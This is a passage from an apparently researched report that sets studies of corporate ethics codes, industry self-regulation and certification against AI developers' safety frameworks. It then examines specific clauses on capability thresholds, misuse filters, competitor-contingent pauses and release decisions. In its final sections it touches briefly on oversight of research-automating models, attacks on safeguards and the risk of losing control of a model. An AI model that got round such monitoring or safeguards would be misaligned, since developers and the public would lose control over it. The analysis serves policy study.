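The distinction between topics and figures is the part of the ESG research that applies most directly to AI frameworks. An equivalent of Hummel and Schlick's method would count the risk domains a framework names, and separately count those with a defined threshold or numerical limit. The two counts already diverge for Microsoft and xAI. Both companies named more domains in 2026, but Microsoft set no risk levels for its new ones and xAI dropped its numerical limits.

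The emissions study also shows why auditors should trace old promises forward, as Zhu did with AI frameworks. An auditor who looked only at the targets companies still reported on would have found a success rate of 88 percent. However, emissions targets have end dates, when a researcher can check whether they were met. Most of the important clauses in safety frameworks apply only if a model reaches some capability, so an outsider may never be able to judge whether they were kept.

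AI developers may also find it harder to drop a promise unnoticed. Only about a dozen have frameworks, and several watchdogs compare each new version with the last. When Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, the change made international news within days, while 85 of the 88 missed emissions targets got no coverage. Publicity didn't make Anthropic keep the promise, but outsiders probably know more about broken or abandoned AI promises than the ESG record would suggest.

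A correlation of 0.1 between disclosure and conduct would be statistically significant only with about 385 companies or more. With twelve AI developers, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.58. If the breadth of a developer's framework is as weakly related to its conduct, in either direction, as disclosure is among polluters, no study of the current companies could detect the relationship.

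Researchers also have no measure of AI developers' conduct comparable to tonnes of toxic waste. Factories pollute every year, in amounts that differ between companies, so a bad record shows up quickly. The catastrophes that frameworks address are rare or have never happened, so nearly every developer has a count of zero. The nearest substitutes are results from standard attacks on models' safeguards, which outsiders can run and companies can't choose. If developers had to publish those results next to the risk domains they claim to cover, the disclosure would be much more like a mine's injury record than a sustainability report.

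## Studies of corporate ethics codes and compliance programmes

A code of ethics sets out a company's moral standards for its staff on matters such as gifts, harassment and insider trading. As with a safety framework, the company writes the rules for itself and decides how many topics to cover. Researchers have studied codes for much longer than safety frameworks, and a few have tested directly whether broader codes are associated with less misconduct.

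Kaptein (2009), in *From Symbolic to Substantive Documents*, ran the most detailed of these tests, using questionnaires from 2,390 Americans at organisations with more than 200 employees. Respondents reported whether their employer's code addressed each of 20 issues, including fair competition, conflicts of interest and environmental protection. Kaptein measured breadth as the number of issues a respondent said the code covered, which averaged about 13.

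Respondents also rated how often they had seen or known first-hand of different kinds of misconduct in the past year, such as colleagues making false promises to customers or offering improper gifts. The scale ran from 1 ("never") to 5 ("always"). The average was 1.40, so most people reported little misconduct.

Employees who described broader codes reported less misconduct. The correlation was -0.30, so breadth on its own accounted for about 9 percent of the variation in reported misconduct. The correlation for simply having a code was -0.15, which accounted for about 2 percent.

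### What happens to the effect of breadth

Kaptein then added other factors to see how much of the association remained. Two were how often the company communicated its code and whether information about the code was available, clear and useful. Two more were how firmly senior and local managers had each embedded the code in daily work. Employees rated each level of management on six points, such as whether managers set reasonable targets, were good role models and would respond properly to misconduct.

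The table shows the standardised coefficient on breadth at each step. The last column converts it into points on the five-point misconduct scale, for a code that covers about five more issues.

| Factors in the model besides breadth | Coefficient on breadth | Difference in misconduct score |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the company has a code | -0.355 | -0.19 |
| Also how often and how well it communicates the code | -0.157 | -0.08 |
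| Also how firmly managers embed the code | -0.055 | -0.03 |
| Also how these factors combine with each other | 0.041 | Not distinguishable from zero |

Controlling for how employees rate the communication of their codes removes more than half of the association. Also controlling for how they rate their managers removes about two thirds of the rest, leaving a difference of 0.03 points on a scale from 1 to 5. This difference is statistically significant in a sample this large but hardly matters in practice. Local management had by far the strongest coefficient in that model, at -0.365.

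This decline may occur because good managers both write broad codes and prevent misconduct, in which case adding topics to a code would achieve little. Alternatively, a broad code may give managers more to explain and enforce, in which case holding management constant hides part of the code's effect. The survey data can't show which explanation is right because the variables were all measured at the same time. For predicting misconduct alone, the original -0.30 is more relevant, whatever explains it.

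The association between breadth and misconduct also seemed to depend on local management. Kaptein found a significant interaction between breadth and local management (coefficient -0.119). Where local managers embedded the code much more firmly than average, a broader code went with slightly less misconduct (roughly -0.07). Where they embedded it much less firmly, a broader code went with more misconduct (about 0.15 by the same calculation). The second figure is probably too high, because among the quarter of employees with the lowest scores for local management, Kaptein found no significant association between breadth and misconduct. When both levels of management scored low, nothing else about the code made a significant difference.

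### Whose knowledge the survey measured

Kaptein's survey recorded what employees believed their company's code covered, and it counted "unsure" as a no. Kaptein did not read the codes themselves. Two people at the same company could therefore give the same code scores of 8 and 18. Employees who have had good training will remember more topics, so this measure of breadth partly measures training. Counting the topics in the code itself measures something else, and the -0.30 may not apply to it.

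Readers can also infer little about a code's rules from the list of issues it covers. As Kaptein points out, a code that mentions gifts might ban all of them or allow all of them.

The sample is puzzling too. Kaptein says the analysis of codes' content excluded people whose company had no code. About 1,700 respondents said their company had one, but the regressions cover nearly 2,200 people. Perhaps some respondents who were unsure whether their company had a code answered questions about it anyway, even though Kaptein counted them as having none.

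In the fullest models, having a code was associated with slightly more misconduct, and *Toward Effective Codes* (Kaptein, 2011), the published version, reports that codes can even be counter-effective. This result is hard to trust because some of the people in the "no code" group had apparently rated a code's breadth and clarity, so it isn't clear what the coefficient means.

### Breadth of text and breadth of machinery

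A company with a short code can also have a broad compliance programme, with many working arrangements that support the code, such as training, audits, investigations and penalties.

Kaptein later studied machinery in a survey of 5,065 employees of American companies, which looked at nine parts of an ethics programme. The more parts a company had, the less misconduct its employees reported. Five parts had a direct association with less misconduct:

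- a code of ethics
- training and communication
- accountability policies
- monitoring and auditing
- policies for investigating and correcting misconduct

Accountability policies had the strongest association with less misconduct. An ethics officer, a hotline and incentive policies were only indirectly related to misconduct, and pre-employment screening was not related to it. Even a count of the measures a company has in place can mislead, because it gives screening as much weight as accountability policies.

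A 1994 American survey by the Ethics Resource Center suggests that an ethics code without other support can backfire. Employees had a worse view of conduct in their workplace when their company had only a code, and a better view when it also had ethics training and an ethics office. Employees may take an unsupported code as a sign that management cares mostly about appearances.

Outside testing and a named person who can block a release are ways to put an AI framework into practice, whereas a list of risk domains only describes what the framework covers. Unfortunately, outsiders usually learn about these measures from the framework itself, as SaferAI did when it scored the frameworks.

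### Checking codes against government records

Studies that use official records don't depend on employees' opinions. In 1987 M. Cash Mathews compared large American manufacturers' codes with the civil actions that four federal agencies had brought against the companies between 1973 and 1980. Mathews also measured each code's breadth as the share of 64 possible issues it addressed. According to Kaptein and Schwartz, in *The Effectiveness of Business Codes*, the study found that codes had a slight but not significant effect on illegal behaviour. Kaptein also writes that neither having a code nor its content made a significant difference. Later writers give the sample as 202, 337 or 485 companies, perhaps because they count companies at different stages of the study.

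Metzger, Dalton and Hill (1993), in *The Organization of Ethics and the Ethics of Organizations*, note that in Mathews's data, a company's size and industry were far more closely related to violations than whether it had a code. Companies whose codes stressed the firm's reputation had more violations. Mathews suggested that executives at law-abiding companies may not feel the need to convince others of their good name, which is what legitimacy theory would predict.

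The choice of topics may explain part of the null result. Mathews found that codes concentrated on illegal acts and employee misconduct and put little emphasis on the environment, product quality or safety. Cressey and Moore (1983) analysed 119 codes and found that they gave more attention to misconduct likely to reduce profits than to similar misconduct that might raise them. For example, an employee who takes a bribe from a supplier costs the company money, while one who dumps waste saves it money. A code could cover dozens of ways to cheat the company but hardly mention the offences for which regulators fine it. The number of topics covered would then predict violations poorly, even if staff fully obeyed the code.

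In 2002, McKendall, DeMarr and Jones-Rikkers tested whether corporate compliance programmes reduced violations of federal workplace-safety rules. Krawiec, in a 2003 law review article on "cosmetic compliance", describes the programmes they studied as nearly identical to those recommended by American sentencing guidelines, except that the study left out the appointment of a specific person in charge. The programmes had no effect on violations overall. Companies with more of the recommended arrangements had more wilful and repeat violations, the kinds that managers are most likely to know about.

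| | What employees reported | What government records showed |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth of text | Less misconduct, though very little of the association remains after accounting for management | No significant difference |
| Breadth of machinery | Less misconduct | No fewer violations, and more wilful and repeat ones |

The contrast between broad codes and broad compliance programmes is therefore less clear than Kaptein's surveys alone suggest. In this small set of studies, the results depended more on the source of the data than on which kind of breadth was measured.

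Other research on official records is mixed. *Motive, Opportunity, Choice, and Corporate Illegality* (McKendall and Wagner, 1997) studied serious environmental violations at 80 American industrial companies and found that a company's ethical climate mattered only in combination with other factors, such as its size or profitability. *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime* (Schell-Busey, 2009) reports a study by Schnatterly that compared 57 companies that had committed an economic crime with 57 similar companies that had no record of crime over ten years. That study found that codes did make a significant difference.

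### Why surveys and records disagree

The simplest explanation is that employees answered questions about the code and about misconduct in the same questionnaire, and those who like their employer may give it the benefit of the doubt on both. If goodwill had a correlation of 0.55 with the answers on breadth and -0.55 with the answers on misconduct, it would produce a correlation of -0.30 between them even if the code had no effect. Those are strong correlations, but about 0.23 and -0.23 would be enough to produce the -0.055 that remained after Kaptein accounted for communication and management.

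The problem is worse for the management scores, the strongest predictor in the survey, because they partly measure the outcome they are used to predict. Two of the six statements employees rated were that managers would never authorise unethical conduct to meet business goals and that they would respond appropriately if they learned of it. An employee who has watched a manager mislead a customer will disagree with the first statement and also report the incident as misconduct.

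Kaptein defends the survey on the grounds that many of its questions asked about facts, such as whether a code covers a topic, and that the respondents were practised at filling in questionnaires. Kaptein also argues that a good code teaches people to recognise misconduct, so they may report more of it, in which case the survey would understate the code's benefit. This is plausible, but checking it would require a measure of misconduct that doesn't depend on the same employees.

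Official records are also biased. They include only the violations that an agency detected and pursued, and Kaptein and Schwartz suggest that companies with codes might be easier targets for regulators. Companies may also write a code because they face legal action. A company with a bad safety record one year could then have a thorough compliance programme the next, and the programme would appear to be associated with violations that came before it. McKendall and colleagues' study covered more than one point in time, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

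The two kinds of study also measure different conduct. Surveys pick up harassment by colleagues, which rarely appears in regulators' files, but they might miss a faulty safety guard on a machine that a regulator would record. A code could reduce everyday misbehaviour among staff without affecting executives' decisions about cost and safety, which are usually more important for AI developers.

American law gives companies a reason to build compliance programmes whether or not they work. Under 1991 guidelines, a company convicted of a federal crime could have its fine cut by up to 60 percent if it had an effective programme. Krawiec reports that only two organisations received this reduction between 1994 and 2001, but argues that large companies also used their programmes to negotiate settlements. McKendall and colleagues speculated that some companies with wilful violations were using their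 programmes to hide managers' involvement or limit liability. Their data can't show intent, but the legal benefits make a programme a weaker sign that a company takes care.

### Seventy-nine studies and a tally

Kaptein and Schwartz reviewed 79 empirical studies of whether codes work, published before 2008:

| Finding | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| Codes are effective | 35% |
| The relationship is weak but positive | 16% |
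| No significant relationship | 33% |
| Mixed results | 14% |
| Codes are counterproductive | One study |

About half of the studies therefore found at least some benefit. This tally gives a survey of a few dozen students the same weight as a study of hundreds of companies. It also lists Mathews's study under three different findings, and it includes another study among those that found codes effective even though, according to the review's text, that study's respondents saw no improvement in behaviour.

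The methods are a bigger concern. About 61 percent of the studies relied on people's perceptions, and only four used more or less objective data. Kaptein and Schwartz found that questionnaires generally gave more positive results than other methods, especially when people judged their own company's code. In one survey, 91 percent of managers said they were satisfied with theirs. Most of the studies also looked only at whether a code existed, so the tally provides almost no evidence about the effect of a code's breadth.

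Schell-Busey's meta-analysis of 36 studies found that codes, their enforcement and support from top management all had positive, significant effects on ethical decisions and behaviour. However, the average covers judgements and intentions as well as conduct, and an employee can easily know the right thing to do and not do it. Somers (2001), in *Ethical codes of conduct and organizational context*, found a similar split among 613 management accountants. Those whose companies had codes perceived less wrongdoing but were no more likely to report what they saw.

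Codes appear less effective in interviews than in questionnaires. Mark Schwartz, who co-wrote the review with Kaptein, spoke at length to 57 employees of four large Canadian companies. Most said that the code had not changed their behaviour, and some had never consulted it. Codes may still have an effect, since people can absorb a rule without remembering where they learned it, but these interviews give reason to doubt that adding another topic to an already broad code would change much.

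Some researchers in this field also have a stake in the answer. Kaptein was a director at KPMG Integrity and had helped more than 40 companies develop codes, but still concluded that a code alone achieves little. Ethical Systems' *Compliance & Ethics Programs* warns that vendors of compliance services conduct or commission much of the survey research on whether programmes work. It also notes that several companies won awards or praise for their ethics while engaged in serious wrongdoing that later came to light.

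### Before-and-after evidence and experiments

*An Updated Inquiry into the Study of Corporate Codes of Ethics* (Babri, Davidson and Helin, 2019) reviewed another 100 empirical papers from 2005 to 2016. In far fewer studies have researchers changed a code and observed what happens, and more surveys would not settle the question.

Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport provides a rare before-and-after measurement. Six months after it introduced a new code, damage to company vehicles had fallen by 25 percent, according to its own records. This measure doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of management. But the airport wasn't compared with a similar one that had no new code, so a milder winter or a new parking layout could also explain the drop.

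Experiments can isolate the effect of a code, but usually in less realistic settings. In a 1982 study by Ford and colleagues, participants imagined that their boss had made a large error that made a project look very profitable, and then asked them to sign the false version and destroy the real figures. Some participants learned that the company's code covered exactly this situation and granted amnesty to anyone who told the boss's superior. Others learned that the code had no such provision. The two groups' decisions differed by only 3 percent, so even a directly relevant provision that protects employees can have little effect when a boss tells them to break the rules.

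Petersen and Krings reached a similar conclusion from experiments on discrimination in hiring. Kaptein quotes their finding that codes become "toothless tigers, no matter how detailed and specific they are" when management doesn't follow them. In another experiment, business students responded to a code only when it carried sanctions.

A more recent experiment tested the wording of codes on 1,005 managers at a European multinational. The researchers varied features of a code, such as whether it gave examples, and asked managers how they would act in a hypothetical situation and whether they would report misconduct. Because all the managers worked for the same company, differences in company culture or size couldn't explain the results. Having a code made no difference in itself, but positive illustrations and text that offered guidance worked well. Threats of sanctions worked less well. Here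 too, adding a topic to the document didn't produce the corresponding behaviour, as a passage about whistleblowing made managers no more willing to report misconduct.

Managers who had attended repeated, specific training also gave more ethical answers than those with general training. But the researchers did not assign the training, so more conscientious managers may have attended more of it. Only about a fifth of the invited managers took part, and none of them faced a real temptation.

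The results of the student and European experiments on sanctions seem to conflict. This may be because a written threat differs from a penalty people expect to receive, but that is a guess, since neither experiment involved punishing anyone.

### Advertised values and managers' integrity

Many companies also publish a short list of values, which is closer to a list of AI principles than to a safety framework. Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2011), in *The Value of Corporate Values*, found that 85 percent of the large American companies they studied posted values on their websites, most often innovation and integrity. The advertised values did not correlate with the values held by the companies' employees, or even by their managers.

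*The Value of Corporate Culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2015), the later version of this research, compared companies' values with their performance. Proclaimed values appeared irrelevant to performance, but companies performed better when employees saw top managers as trustworthy and ethical. *Guiso, Sapienza, and Zingales on Corporate Culture* (Klein, 2013) points out that the data come from a single period, so employees could have thought better of their managers because the company was doing well. Guiso and colleagues tried to correct for this halo effect.

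A study of 240 Canadian companies by Donker, Poff and Zahir, however, found that the more values a company's code mentioned, the higher its market value relative to the book value of its assets. The two results don't directly conflict, because this study looked at values in codes and the other looked at values on websites. Neither outcome measures conduct, since a company can be profitable because it behaves badly.

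The finding on managers is more useful here because, as in Kaptein's survey, employees' opinions of their managers were more informative than what the company had published. Outsiders rarely have that information about AI developers. An anonymous survey could collect it by asking staff whether their managers would delay a launch over a failed safety test, and whether they had seen one do so. A policy team would find it hard to write the answers in advance, but if ratings or contracts came to depend on them, employees who owned shares in the company would have a reason to answer favourably.

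## Industry self-regulation with and without outside enforcement

Ethics codes differ from company to company, so it's hard to separate the effect of a code from the effect of the company that wrote it. Some trade associations make all their members sign the same code. Researchers can then compare members with non-members, and can repeat the comparison if the association later changes how it checks compliance.

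The best-studied example is Responsible Care, a programme of the American chemical industry. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14 percent of Americans had a favourable opinion of the industry, down from 30 percent a decade earlier. Under the programme, the main trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, required every member to adopt ten principles and six codes. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), count more than 100 management practices in the codes, on subjects from emergency planning to how customers use the products.

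The document was broad, but it listed what companies had to set up without specifying what they had to achieve. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress each year, and the chief executive signed the result. The association, whose approach one of its board members described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", could revoke a company's membership but had never expelled anyone for falling short.

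### Did members clean up faster?

American factories have had to report their toxic releases to the Environmental Protection Agency since 1987. King and Lenox used those reports to follow 3,606 chemical facilities, owned by about 1,500 companies, until 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

Members improved more slowly than non-members on this measure. The gap was small, about a ninth of a standard deviation a year, and it was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. But that second test had little data, because it relied on the few companies that joined or left after 1990.

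Comparing the years before and after the programme began is more informative. Before 1990, the association's members were cutting their total emissions about as fast as other companies. Afterwards, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. This gap stayed significant after controlling for fixed differences between companies.

King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have shifted public and campaigners' attention to companies outside it. Another possibility is that members had already made their cheapest emissions cuts. Members appeared to be dirtier than non-members and so should have had more cheap cuts left, but they may have appeared dirtier only because they reported their emissions more carefully.

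Toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period. Someone who saw only that figure and the members' self-assessments could easily have concluded that Responsible Care was working.

### Who joins a voluntary programme

King and Lenox found that companies were more likely to belong to Responsible Care if they were large, mainly made chemicals or had names that business students recognised. These companies had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But companies were also more likely to belong if they polluted heavily for their size and line of business, or if they were in dirtier parts of the industry.

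Joining an industry code can shield a poor performer from criticism, because outsiders find it harder to tell clean and dirty companies apart when both are members. After an accident, a member can also argue that it followed accepted practice. A good performer may join because it already does most of what the code requires and gets the publicity with little extra effort.

Either kind of selection can mislead a researcher. Suppose a programme cuts each member's emissions by 10 percent, but the companies that join start at 200 tonnes each while the others emit 100. Members will end up at 180 tonnes, so a simple comparison with non-members will make a useful programme look harmful. If the joiners had started at 50 tonnes and the programme had done nothing, it would appear to have halved their emissions.

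Comparing rates of improvement instead of levels removes some of this bias, but companies may also join because they expect improvement to be hard, or because they already plan to improve. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this with instruments, which are factors that make a company more likely to join but shouldn't otherwise affect the outcome. For example, political pressure over a Dow plant in New Jersey might lead Dow to join, and membership would then also apply to its plant in Louisiana. That pressure gives Dow no direct reason to clean up in Louisiana, so any change there is more likely to come from the programme.

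The study covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of reductions.

The size of the effect is uncertain. In an earlier version of the research, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, most estimates showed no clear effect on pollution relative to a plant's workforce, and several showed increases of 7 to 9 percent in toxic air pollution. The method also assumes that a company doesn't spread cleaner technology from one of its plants to another. Neither version found that the programme reduced the average member's pollution, even after allowing for the possibility that companies joined because they were struggling.

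### The same code and fewer accidents

The two economists reached a very different result for safety, which Responsible Care also covered. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they counted accidents that killed at least one worker or put at least three in hospital, which employers must report by law. Member plants had 1.59 of these accidents a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.12 at other plants. After correcting for selection into the programme, though, the economists estimated that membership had prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 member plants, a fall of 69 percent.

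The instrument was the share of a company's toxic releases covered by strict air-pollution rules. A company that had to cut those releases anyway could join the self-regulation program at little extra cost, so the share should predict joining. It should have little direct effect on explosions, because equipment that cleans exhaust gases does little to prevent them.

| Type of accident | Estimated yearly rate per 100 member plants without the programme | With the programme |
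|---|---|---|
| All reported accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 |
| Accidents related to the code or to process safety | 6.70 | 0.95 |
| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 |

These estimates can't all be right. The accidents in the second row are a subset of those in the first, so the second figure can't be 6.70 when the first is 4.31. The first two reductions are also significant only at the 10 percent level, and the one for fatal accidents isn't significant. When the economists matched members with similar non-members, the reduction was 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Matching can't account for unmeasured differences, but 0.66 seems more believable than 2.99. The programme may well have prevented some accidents, though probably far fewer than the headline estimate.

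Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the contrast with pollution to what each goal costs a company. Fewer accidents mean lower insurance and liability costs, and a company can prevent some accidents just by getting senior managers to focus on safety. Cutting toxic releases often takes expensive new equipment, and a company might gain nothing from it because the law didn't restrict several of the chemicals. By the same reasoning, an AI developer is more likely to keep a promise to guard its model weights, which are its most valuable property, than one to delay a profitable release.

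### When outside auditors arrived

From 2005 the trade association required every member to pass audits of its headquarters and facilities by accredited firms, instead of assessing itself. The first round was due by the end of 2007. If the lack of outside checks had been the main problem, members should then have started to improve faster than non-members.

*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, a preliminary draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), compared the two groups' air emissions between 1995 and 2010 and found that certification made no statistically significant difference. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* made a similar comparison of accidents at 1,460 facilities and also found no significant effect, even after accounting for selection.

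The auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting environmental goals and tracking its progress towards them. They didn't require a particular level of emissions, so a company with an excellent system and unambitious goals could still get its certificate.

Laws and regulations had also come to cover more of the activities in Responsible Care, from 13 percent in 1988 to 75 percent by 2002. Non-members were by then legally required to do much of what members had promised, so certification could add less.

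Andrew King, who co-wrote the original study, has argued that effective programmes combine impartial evaluation with outside coercion, such as the threat of regulation (Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*). The American nuclear industry had both. Its association, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, twice passed its own assessments of members to the government's nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees, cited by King and Lenox, considered this programme highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. His was a close study of a single case. The industry also had few companies and little competition, so its success can't be attributed to enforcement alone.

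### A certified standard that seems to work

ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, is the strongest counter-example to the disappointing results on certification. It too requires outside audits of a company's system without setting emission levels. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash studied about 3,700 American facilities and found that joining improved a facility's compliance with government regulations.

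Researchers have also studied pollution itself. Vidovic and colleagues describe two studies, one by Potoski and Prakash and one by Michael Toffel, as the most systematic comparisons over time between facilities that adopted the standard and those that didn't. Both found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more. However, King and colleagues found that certification gave outsiders information about a company's efforts to improve its management but was not associated with lower emissions.

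*Which Types of Environmental Management Systems Are Related to Greater Environmental Improvements* (2020) compared manufacturers in seven countries. To correct for selection, it used a two-stage model that first estimates which companies adopt a system. Companies with any environmental management system did better than those without one, even if the system was incomplete or uncertified. Certified companies improved across more kinds of environmental impact.

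ISO 14001 may also attract different companies than Responsible Care did. Prakash and Potoski argue in *The Voluntary Environmentalists* that the standard's reputational value is highest for companies with middling records, whereas Responsible Care drew more polluting ones. Facilities also chose to undergo ISO audits, while Responsible Care imposed audits on companies that were already members. A company that volunteers for an audit may have been about to improve anyway, and no statistical correction can fully rule that out.

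Companies with the same certificate can behave quite differently. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that certified companies in China chose how fully to comply based on how closely their customers monitored them and whether they expected those customers to punish a breach.

### Promises to police oneself

Some industrial facilities in the United States have promised to find and correct their own violations of environmental law. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) used data from 1993 to 2003 to examine when facilities covered by the Clean Air Act kept such promises. Facilities were more likely to do so when regulators heavily monitored them and their competitors.

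Facilities were more likely to follow through on a promise to reform if they were under surveillance, but also if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Surveillance and threats are both forms of pressure, so their effects might be expected to be similar. A plausible explanation for the difference is that a facility that promises reform to escape a penalty has less reason to follow through once the regulator accepts the promise, while a facility under surveillance still has to consider that inspectors may come back.

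Facilities with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to keep their commitments. A company's past record therefore remains informative after it signs a new commitment, and commitments are least reliable from the companies that most need to improve. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

### Conditions inside the factory

Outside pressure still has to reach the people who do the work. Many global brands require suppliers to follow a labour code on matters such as working hours, minimum wages and safety, and send auditors to check. *Coupling Labor Codes of Conduct and Supplier Labor Practices* (Bird, Short and Toffel, 2019) examined 3,276 suppliers in 55 countries to find which ones brought their practices closer to the code between audits.

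| Feature of the supplier | How closely practice followed the code |
|---|---|
| Piece-rate pay, where workers earn money for each item they make | Less closely |
| A certified management system | More closely |
| A union | More closely |
| Both certification and a union | Faster improvement |

Piece rates reward speed, and a supplier that depends on speed has a reason not to apply its code of conduct on the production line. Certification and unions partly offset this effect. An AI company that pays bonuses for shipping a model on time creates a similar conflict with its safety framework, and an outsider could learn something about how much the framework matters by finding out what the company rewards its staff for.

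Suppliers adopted a code because their customers pressed them to, not to improve their image, which reduces one source of selection bias. But unions and pay systems weren't randomly assigned, and a factory owner who tolerates a union may treat workers better in other ways. The study also compares only factories under a code, so it shows where codes work better, not how conditions would have developed without one.

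Private codes also seem to work best in countries where other institutions put pressure on companies. *Reinforcing Regulatory Regimes*, by Toffel, Short and Ouellet, found that suppliers adhered to labour codes best in countries with binding commitments to workers' rights, a free press and active campaign groups.

### Results that depend on someone else's measurements

Most of this research was possible only because a government already required companies to report the outcome. King and Lenox note that a study like theirs would be "almost impossible" in many industries.

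| Outcome | Who recorded it | Nearest equivalent for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic releases | Factories, in annual reports required by law | Results of standard attacks on models, which outsiders run on a few companies |
| Serious accidents | Employers, under a legal duty to report them | Incident databases built mostly from news reports, and some recent reporting duties |
| Breaches of environmental law | Government regulators | Watchdogs' readings of frameworks and model cards |
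| Working conditions | Auditors working for customers | Outside testers whom the developer has invited |

The findings on Responsible Care depend most on such data. Without the release reports, nobody could have shown that members were improving more slowly, and without mandatory accident reports, nobody could have shown a safety benefit. In the self-policing study, regulators' surveillance made facilities more likely to keep their promises, and regulators' records let researchers check whether they did. The supplier study depends least on regulators, because large customers paid for the inspections. Governments and companies that buy AI in bulk could demand similar inspections of developers without waiting for a regulator to build a national database.

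Even with better measurements, researchers would lack a comparison group for AI developers. Responsible Care covered about a tenth of American chemical companies, so its members could be compared with more than a thousand non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in industries with only a few large companies, nearly all of them tend to join a programme at about the same time, which makes its effect hard to identify. The leading American AI developers all published frameworks within about eighteen months of each other, so a researcher would struggle to find a similar company without one.

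## Framework clauses and laws that constrain a release decision

A clause constrains a company only if it would forbid some release. A promise to apply safeguards "as appropriate" forbids nothing. xAI's old limit on lying did forbid releasing Grok Code Fast 1, although xAI released the model anyway. The same test applies to every feature that might bind a developer.

The answers depend on which version of each framework is assessed. Stelling and colleagues mostly scored documents from 2025. Since then, Anthropic has issued version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026), Google DeepMind has issued version 3.1 of its framework and Meta version 2 (both April 2026), and xAI has rewritten its framework. OpenAI was still revising its April 2025 framework in August.

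### Thresholds and safeguards

OpenAI's threshold for self-improving AI includes a number. A model is Critical if it produces a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in "1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI has promised to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, and outsiders could at least argue about whether a model has reached the threshold.

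Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework had a similar figure, describing AI that sped up research substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. Version 3.0 changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates", and it's hard to name a rate that would clearly meet that threshold. The Future of Life Institute found that the thresholds in version 3.1 are still all qualitative. Vague thresholds are normal in the industry, and eight of the twelve companies SaferAI rated scored 10 percent or less for numerical thresholds.

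A measurable threshold has little effect if the developer doesn't have to change much when a model reaches it. Anthropic counts AI research as automated if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the rate of progress. Once either condition is met, Anthropic promises security projects, closer monitoring of its own AI development and published reports. It doesn't promise to stop, and writes that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about the safety of AI this advanced.

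Anthropic's clause on known biological and chemical weapons is firmer. It requires filters "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", the company's first filters of this kind. That forbids releasing a new model with weaker protection than earlier models had, and outside testers could check compliance by running the same attacks on both. Google DeepMind only lists safeguards against misuse that it "may include", which doesn't rule anything out.

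Google DeepMind's framework is more specific about theft. It matches each threshold to a security level from the research institute RAND, with the strictest level for models that could automate AI research. However, these levels are only recommendations, and the framework adopts RAND's goals and principles but not RAND's concrete measures.

Companies generally describe security more precisely than safeguards against misuse, probably because they can borrow from decades of cybersecurity practice. Amazon, for example, names the encryption standards it uses. But no company scored above 10 percent for stating how well its misuse safeguards must work, such as by requiring that less than 1 percent of attempts to get around them succeed. xAI's limit of 1 in 20 restricted questions was arguably such a standard, but xAI has since deleted it.

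### Clauses that follow competitors

Some clauses forbid a release only while rivals are also holding back comparable models. For example, a model can reach Meta's highest risk level if releasing it could "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. If a rival's model already makes that attack possible, Meta's model doesn't meet this criterion.

OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its safeguards in light of what other developers have released. It must acknowledge the adjustment publicly, the overall risk of severe harm must not rise, and OpenAI's safeguards must stay more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI therefore can't simply match the least careful company, but if that company gets worse, the standard OpenAI has to beat gets lower. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind added a similar allowance in version 3.0 of its framework.

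Anthropic's current policy promises a delay in two situations, and both require that it has a model past the research-automation threshold or, in the first case, is about to have one:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs.

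The obvious gap in the policy is that Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in a close race where at least one rival is careless, though it would "strongly consider" doing so. The omission isn't unreasonable, because a pause by one company in that situation hurts the company most and protects the public least. Still, it makes the policy least binding under the conditions that worry people most.

Companies can still be more cautious than their clauses require. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reported on November 30 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. An outsider could hardly have predicted this from the policy, which lets Anthropic judge whether either situation applies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario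 Amodei (2026), writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Without a requirement, a developer that holds a model back can later decide to release it.

### Who can stop a release

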